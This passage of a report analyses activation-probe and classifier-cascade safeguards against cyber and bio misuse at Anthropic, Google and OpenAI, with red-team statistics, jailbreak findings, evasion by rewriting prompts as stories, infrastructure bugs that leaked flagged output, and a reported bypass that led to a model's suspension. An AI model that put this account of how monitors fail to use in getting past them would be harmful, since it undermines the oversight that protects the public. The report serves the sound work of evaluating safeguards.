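Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction. It equals −ln σ(z̄ₜ) when y is 1 and −ln(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) when y is 0. The setting τ controls how much extra weight high scores get, and the researchers used τ = 1.

For example, if an exchange has only three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so almost all the loss comes from the last position. The table compares the weighted loss with a plain average over the three positions.

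| Label of the exchange | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to pass the harmless opening and flag the end. The plain average still penalises it heavily for the opening, while the weighted loss gives it almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, flagging the end would have blocked a legitimate answer, and the weighted loss penalises this about three times as heavily as the plain average does.

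In tests, smoothing and weighting each lowered attack success, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the loss function that Sharma and colleagues designed for the first-generation output classifier.

### What the cascade saves

A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in its input. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B uses 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token, assuming the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

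The probe needs so little compute that nearly all of a cascade's compute goes to the exchanges it escalates. Using the same figures, a system that escalates 5.5% of tokens to the 4-billion-parameter model needs on average 0.055 × 8 billion + 0.0004 billion, or about 440 million operations per token, which is about 18 times fewer than running that model on every token. The probe accounts for less than 0.1% of the total, so the way to reduce the total is to escalate less.

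Anthropic reports a larger saving, about 40-fold, because it compares the production system with the earlier single exchange classifier rather than with the production system's own second stage run on everything. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.0, which roughly agrees with the published ratios. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the last-generation one, and 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

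### What the activations added

A probe takes little compute, which would be reason enough to use it as a filter. To test whether it also detects attacks that a text classifier misses, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. At that setting, the probe let through fewer attacks than a very small text classifier and almost as few as the one based on Haiku 4.5.

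Averaging the probe's output with the Haiku classifier's worked best. It beat either one alone, and it beat a combination of two text classifiers by a wide margin. On the attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All of them had the same kind of training data, so the probe seems to get information from the activations that the text classifiers do not get from the words.

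This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to measure it, although weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally did nearly as well. More importantly, the attacks were a fixed set, and the attackers were not trying to deceive this probe.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. An average refusal rate over all traffic does not show this clearly, because most conversations have nothing to do with biology or chemistry. People with a legitimate interest in the subjects the system guards are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues had seen the same problem in the first generation, whose extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

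### Four systems under red-teaming

Anthropic put four versions through a bounty programme, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Red teamers had eight target questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer on a checklist of key details. An attack that got more than five of the eight answered was a "high-risk vulnerability".

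The table gives the results from the January 2026 version of the paper, whose main figures also appear in the ICLR 2026 proceedings. The last column was calculated for this report from the published counts.

| System | Computing (first row = 100) | Live queries refused, % | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
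| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The probe-based system needs about an eighth as much computing power as the two-stage cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

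The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations to 0.05% for the new system. But when Anthropic ran its own implementation of the older design on live traffic, the rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The production system also refuses somewhat more than the two versions immediately before it. All of these rates include refusals of harmful requests, so none is a pure false positive rate.

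The robustness result rests on a single high-risk vulnerability. Red teamers found it during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacking the production system, and it took 30 hours to develop. The exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.025, where the chance of seeing one or more would be 2.5%, to 5.57, where the chance of seeing one or none would be 2.5%. Dividing both by 198 thousand queries gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The same method gives 0.010 to 0.032 for the oldest system.

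These ranges overlap, but that does not prove the systems are equally robust, so a direct comparison is better. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, the production system would have at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time by chance. The improvement may well be real, but this is weak evidence for it. There is hardly any evidence that the production system improves on the two-stage cascade, which had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At that rate, one would expect about 1.7 in the production system's 198,000 queries.

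Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat each query as an independent trial. A red teamer refines one idea over hundreds of queries, and several people may use the same technique, so the effective number of trials is much smaller. The production system received 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that scripts sent many of them.

The testing conditions also changed between systems. From the two-stage cascade onwards, Anthropic gave red teamers sample questions with their marking schemes and replaced four of the eight questions. It also raised the top reward and cut rewards for attacks that answered only a few questions. The extra information probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems' low rates more impressive. The lower rewards for partial success may have had the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for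 the number of queries but could not adjust for these changes.

Constitutional Classifiers++ also reports that 30 hours is the longest minimum time to a first vulnerability among the four systems. But that system had only one vulnerability, so its minimum is the time that one took to find. The shortest of another system's 13 times would tend to be lower even if both systems were equally hard to break.

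### Outside experts and the claim of no universal jailbreak

Anthropic reports that no red teamer found a universal jailbreak of the production system, defined as one attack that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic discloses in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version without probes. That version's vulnerability rate in the bounty programme was 0.0088 per thousand queries, well within the uncertainty around the production system's rate. Its low rate therefore did not mean that specialists would fail to break it, and the same may be true of the production system.

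Flaws outside the classifier can also defeat it. During the prototype tests in 2024–25, a bug caused an apparent universal jailbreak in one report by letting up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that other infrastructure bugs also created effective jailbreaks, and they list reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement. They also warn that developers who rely only on automated tests may tune a system to a narrow set of cases.

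Anthropic also argues that the probe is trustworthy because an attacker can craft inputs that trick Claude's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The published tests do not establish this, because the strong results on activations came from a fixed set of attacks and the red-teaming of the production system did not compare it with the same system without the probe. The 2025 study had raised the opposite worry, that a probe could be easier to defeat because it is part of the model under attack. Circuit breakers are a reason for caution, since attackers defeated them by finding inputs that produced different activations, though an attacker with only black-box access to Claude would have a harder job than the researchers who broke those open models.

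### What the system took from refusal research

Anthropic describes its probes as a technique that "builds on our interpretability research", but their connection to research on refusal is much looser. The probes learn from exchanges labelled harmful or harmless according to the constitution, not from whether Claude refused. Cunningham and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on probes and later work on reading and steering activations, and they mention circuit breakers and latent adversarial training as related methods. They do not cite the 2024 paper on the refusal direction.

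A probe of this kind could have existed without that paper. It needs activations in which harmful content is easy to detect, labelled data, and a training method suited to answers that arrive one token at a time. Yeo and colleagues' study of refusal does help explain why training on harm rather than refusal makes sense, since their ordinary probe still detected harm in jailbreaks that Llama had answered.

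## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind described its own probes in January 2026, the same month as Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They say their findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

Cyberattacks are hard for any filter to detect because many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. A student asking how a famous data breach happened, or a programmer asking for a security check of some code, uses much of the same vocabulary as an attacker. The probes also check only the prompt, so they can't catch an attack that appears only in the answer. Anthropic had begun checking questions and answers together for that reason, and Kramár and colleagues name probes on the model's outputs as important future work.

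### Short training prompts and very long real ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 prompts. Of these, 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were harmless and 41 were conversations that turned malicious over several messages. Each short attack had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a programmer may well paste in a whole codebase.

Training on long prompts would solve the mismatch, but the activations for such prompts do not fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so they have to be repeatedly swapped in and out. In Google's experiments this made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

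To test probes on long prompts, Google's researchers surrounded short requests with public code until each prompt was close to Gemini's context limit. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

The cause is the same dilution that Anthropic found in its 2025 study, on a much larger scale. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 4 and every other token −2, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A 50-token harmful request produces an average of 1 in a 100-token prompt but −1.9997 in a 900,000-token prompt.

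An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, only partly solves the problem. If each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens would still have only about 5% of the total weight, and the average would be about −1.7. Google's attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones.

### Taking the maximum over windows

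The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for their later experiments takes averages over a short window of tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest average. For the window that ends at token t, the average is

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with both sums running from j = t − w + 1 to j = t

and the probe's score for the prompt is maxₜ v̄ₜ. Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j, αⱼ is the weight the probe gives that token, and w is the length of the window, which they set at ten tokens. The probe computes both v and α from the token's activation, using a small neural network and learned vectors, and it does this with ten separate sets of vectors.

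The weights let a few telling words dominate their window's score. For example, a three-token window with scores of −2, −2 and 4 has a plain average of 0, but weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 raise the average to 2.8. More importantly, the amount of surrounding code no longer matters. Any window inside the 50-token request from the earlier example scores 4, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million.

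Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more windows. If each window of harmless text had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

Some of the designs Google tested produced many false positives on long prompts. The running-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study, which also takes a maximum, missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. A design that took the highest-scoring single token for each of 20 sets of vectors flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe averages within a window, which makes a single stray token less likely to trigger a false positive, and it flagged 1.2%.

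The table gives the published error rates in per cent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
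| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The selected probe did nearly as well on long attacks as the attention probe trained on long prompts, but some of these tests were small. The long-attack percentages are consistent with a test of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed seven and Flash missed 14. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which the table leaves out, are consistent with a test of 61 conversations, of which the running-average probe flagged 46 and the selected probe flagged seven.

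An automated search gives some further support for using a maximum. The researchers gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search covered about 2,500 designs, and both designs the researchers kept for comparison took maximums over tokens. This support is limited because the score AlphaEvolve optimized already included errors on long prompts. On public data sets where the training and test examples were alike, an ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design, so the advantage of the maximum seems specific to prompt length.

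### Probes and language models as classifiers

Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a single weighted score that combines their error rates. The weights are 50 for flagging ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security. The team chose these weights because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many people.

The combined error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits these figures better than their claim elsewhere that a variant of their probe outperforms all the language models. That variant's published error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

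Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the calculation of the combined number probably included a step that the paper does not describe. The ranking also depends on the weights. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe scored slightly better than Pro (0.88% against 0.94%). But at the threshold that suited those weights, the probe missed 69.6% of rewritten attacks.

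This comparison tested the probes only against general language models following an instruction. The researchers tried eight other instructions and found none that was clearly better. The results show that a probe can nearly match a language model that needs far more compute. But because the researchers, unlike Anthropic, did not train a text classifier for the task, the results do not show whether the activations contain useful information that the text lacks.

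### Why a low false positive rate isn't enough

Even with a false positive rate of 0.7%, most of the prompts a probe flags can be harmless if attacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that Gemini receives a million short prompts and 100 of them are attacks. The selected probe would miss 8.6% of the attacks and catch about 91. It would also flag 0.7% of the other 999,900 prompts, which is about 7,000 false alarms. Only one flag in 78 would be a real attack, so a provider that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block innocent users.

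Running Flash on every prompt would not solve this. It would also catch about 91 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms, and it would have to read all million prompts.

Suppose Flash reads only the 7,000 or so prompts that the probe has flagged. If the two classifiers make mistakes independently, about 84 attacks and 21 harmless prompts remain flagged, so 80% of the final flags are real. That assumption is too optimistic, since a harmless prompt that the probe flags by mistake is likely to look suspicious to Flash too. In Google's tests, Flash flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about security. If all the probe's false alarms were questions of that kind, about 990 would remain, and one in 13 final flags would be real. Even in this worse case, the second stage removes most of the false alarms and reads less than 1% of the traffic.

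### The cascade

Google's cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every high-scoring exchange to its second classifier.

The best version with Flash as the second stage deferred about 8% of cases to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that it had a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Using Pro instead of Flash gave worse results at every cost.

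These figures do not fit together well. If every query cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and a cost of one fiftieth would mean deferring 2%. An appendix puts the share of deferred queries at about 3%. The three numbers may count or weight queries differently. The paper shows the cascade's error only as a point on a graph. The researchers drew the curve by trying different values of one setting on the test data, which they do not regard as a problem because they varied nothing else.

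The error bars are also wide. A probe's results depend on the random seed used in training, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The error bars estimate how much the result would change with another 100 versions. Most of the error bars on the graph overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the ranking of the methods.

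The intervals for the cascade may also be unreliable, because they use an approximation that treats its error as an average of the probe's error and Flash's, weighted by how many cases each decides. This gives the cascade an error of about 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The approximation doesn't account for the cascade deferring the cases that are hardest for the probe, which is why it can have a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone.

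The cascade therefore probably does about as well as Flash for a small fraction of the cost. It may also do better than Flash, as McKenzie and colleagues had found that a probe and a language model did better together than apart, but Google's data are too noisy to establish this.

### Prompts rewritten to avoid detection

The hardest test for the selected probe used harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories or scenarios in which the request seemed a natural part. An automatic judge compared Gemini's answer to each rewritten prompt with the answer that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. A rewritten prompt counted only if its answer was at least as harmful, which excluded rewrites that had made the request harmless.

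The selected probe missed 183 of these 431 prompts (42.5%), and Flash missed 89 (20.7%). On a list of known jailbreaks, however, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. A provider that tested only with the known jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe was much more robust than Flash.

The running-average probe missed only 14.2% of the rewritten prompts, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. As with circuit breakers, some of the apparent robustness comes from flagging more inputs overall.

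The attacks in this test were much less adaptive than a determined attacker's would be. The researchers first built an attacker that had ten turns and learned after each one whether the monitor had flagged it and whether the answer was harmful. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt ten times, so they used a single rewrite for the main test. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. The scoring counted a missing response as a success, and in early runs AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers.

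A real attacker can keep trying. If each rewrite had a 42.5% chance of getting past the probe and the chances were independent, five rewrites would have a 94% chance that at least one got past. Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so the true figure would be lower, and the attacker would still have to get a harmful answer out of Gemini itself. But attackers who can retry should get past the probe more than 42.5% of the time.

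Prompts that the probe accepts never reach Flash, a weakness that Anthropic's researchers had warned of in 2025. Kramár and colleagues do not report separately how many rewritten prompts the cascade missed.

Google's researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite Nasr and colleagues' argument that doing so may be impossible. They report no attacks by human red teamers, so their results can't be compared with those from Anthropic's bounty programme. Their evidence supports using the probes to catch careless or unskilled attackers with very little compute.

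### Deployment and later statements

Kramár and colleagues thank a Google team called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to the production service. Their paper does not specify which design Google deployed, what happens to a flagged prompt, or what share of live traffic the probes flag. Outsiders know considerably less about how Google's system works in practice than about Anthropic's, because Anthropic published an escalation rate and a refusal rate.

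As with Anthropic's probes, the link to refusal research is weak. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks as harmful, regardless of whether Gemini refused them. The paper cites Alain and Bengio on probes, and the circuit-breakers paper as an example of a probe built from a small neural network, but it doesn't cite the 2024 work on the refusal direction.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the probe paper, records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This took it past an alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a dangerous capability may be close. The model solved none of 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Google concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution and judged that they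 substantially reduce the risk, but did not publish a measurement. The report mentions query filters and input filtering, which could include probes, but does not name probes.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company first limited access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's hacking abilities, and said it would "iterate on guardrails" before a wider release. Google would have had less reason to restrict access if it had thought its filters were sufficient.

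Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is in use and on how well the cyber safeguards resist attack. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He was also unimpressed by the shorter model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which does not show how hard the red teamers tried or how often they succeeded.

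## Activation classifiers in the 2026 releases of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that, under their own policies, needed strong safeguards against misuse before the public could use them. Both companies included activation classifiers in those safeguards. The quality of the safeguards affected whether a model could stay on sale. In June, a reported gap in Anthropic's safeguards kept its newest model off the market for nearly three weeks.

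### How GPT-5.6 pauses an answer

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the cheapest. It rated all three "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises an internal safeguards report that OpenAI's safety advisory group used to decide whether to recommend release.

The larger models, Sol and Terra, have activation classifiers, but Luna does not. While the model is writing, the classifiers monitor its activations for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content on a sensitive subject. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes sending it. A false alarm from the activation classifier therefore only delays the answer briefly.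 OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Activation classifiers also help sort conversations by topic. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs them alongside the topic classifiers from earlier releases in a fast first stage that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything that either kind of classifier flags goes to a second stage, where a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies classifies each answer by risk category and blocks it if the risk is high.

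OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on difficult cases that experts had checked. The table gives its recall, the percentage of high-risk cases it flagged.

| Domain | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, and the two checks made independent mistakes, overall recall would be about 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The reported overall recall in cybersecurity is hardly higher than the recall for answers alone, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases. OpenAI chose hard and borderline examples, so the system may catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures.

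OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. A stricter rule about what to block probably explains much of the increase, because better detection alone could explain it only if the older safeguards had missed at least nine-tenths of what they were meant to catch. OpenAI describes the new approach as more conservative, and it lets ChatGPT users retry a prompt on a less capable model because the safeguards also interfere with harmless work.

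### Attempts to break GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepts that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. In cybersecurity, it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each step would make little progress.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

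The drop to zero covers only one known attack, which OpenAI had just patched, so it is weak evidence about the next attack. AISI's results are more informative. Its red teams found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve the model's ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects that more testing would reveal similar ones.

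Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI's testers knew the exact wording of the policy, could read the second-stage model's reasoning, and received the classifiers' labels in real time. An outsider would probably need much longer. Even so, a few hours is a short time for a system that OpenAI had searched so heavily. Its automated search had evidently missed what skilled people with good feedback could find.

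### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's highest level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

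Astra keeps the activation classifiers and the two-stage system from GPT-5.6. The main changes are that OpenAI trained the model against more jailbreaks and added a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was also adding activation classifiers to the monitoring of its internal agents, using roughly 20% more compute than the monitored work itself.

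Training the model produced large gains. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra without any classifiers on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to break its earlier models. Sol refused 59.0% of the cyber prompts and 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 91.5% and 97.3%. The comparison is unfair to Sol, since OpenAI chose the prompts for their effect on models like it. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised them.

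SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so some of the improvement came from added caution. The test does not separate the model's own refusals from the classifiers' blocks.

The restrictions also affect people who defend computer systems but don't qualify for Daybreak Blue, a version of OpenAI's access programme with lighter safeguards for verified defenders. Of the tasks that involve writing code to prove that a vulnerability is exploitable, Astra completes 92% in Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it.

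OpenAI's own searches again found new jailbreaks, some of which got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, but that counts only the compute used by the model under attack, so it cannot be compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock blocked behaviour and leave the model able to carry it out. The card's section on jailbreak testing contains no results from AISI, whose testers had broken GPT-5.6 in every round.

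### One Anthropic model, two releases

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable class of models, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It said it would release a model of this class to the public once the safeguards were good enough. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

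Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a few trusted partners, and differs only in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds a fourth area, the development of advanced AI systems. When a classifier detects one of these subjects in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

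The cyber safeguard uses the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, an activation probe followed by a classifier model. Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges as training data, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added attacks from its automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools, since these are the ones that would allow large-scale abuse.

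On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn browser flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The attempts included no effort to evade detection, so the result measures coverage, not resistance to attack.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms to release the model quickly. The classifiers trigger in just under 5% of sessions. The January system refused 0.05% of queries, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because a session may contain many queries and the new classifiers cover far more subjects, including most requests about biology and chemistry.

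The safeguards were tested against attacks more extensively than in most earlier releases. Anthropic's launch post reports that a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. But according to the system card, most of this effort, about 100,000 attempts, targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. It produced two jailbreaks that each worked on one task. The private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. Participants had no direct API access to the model and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker would try to do.

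Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, tried to get each model to complete short cyber tasks that models weaker than Fable could usually manage. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, found one strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards close to Fable's. Adapting the strategy to the launch version took five days.

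AISI tested Fable's final safeguards and got answers to single offensive questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. This looks better than AISI's result for GPT-5.6, but AISI called its findings interim and warned against using the time it needed to judge Fable's relative robustness or to compare it with its tests of other safeguards.

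### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

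The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

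Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Fable. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

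This is a claim about marginal uplift, and the test fits it reasonably well. If a weaker model without Fable's safeguards does the same work, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new in that instance. But the test covers only what the Amazon researchers tried, not what the same technique would have enabled on harder code, where Fable's greater ability would matter. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much help the weaker models got. Confirming a flaw in a piece of code someone has pointed to is much easier than finding it among thousands of lines.

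The details of the bypass come from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in showing that it was minor. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement was about the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle whether the bypass was harmless.

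Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic attributes such false alarms to a deliberate "safety margin". For example, a jailbreak might lower a classifier's estimate that a harmful request is harmful from 70% to 40%, so a classifier that blocks requests at 50% or above would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 30% would catch the request, but would also block every harmless request rated between 30% and 50%. Anthropic had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the reported jailbreaks fell within the margin, among requests that were probably harmless.

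### A scale for jailbreak severity

The dispute was about how serious the bypass was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do as much | Significantly speeds up even experts |
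| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many targets or techniques |
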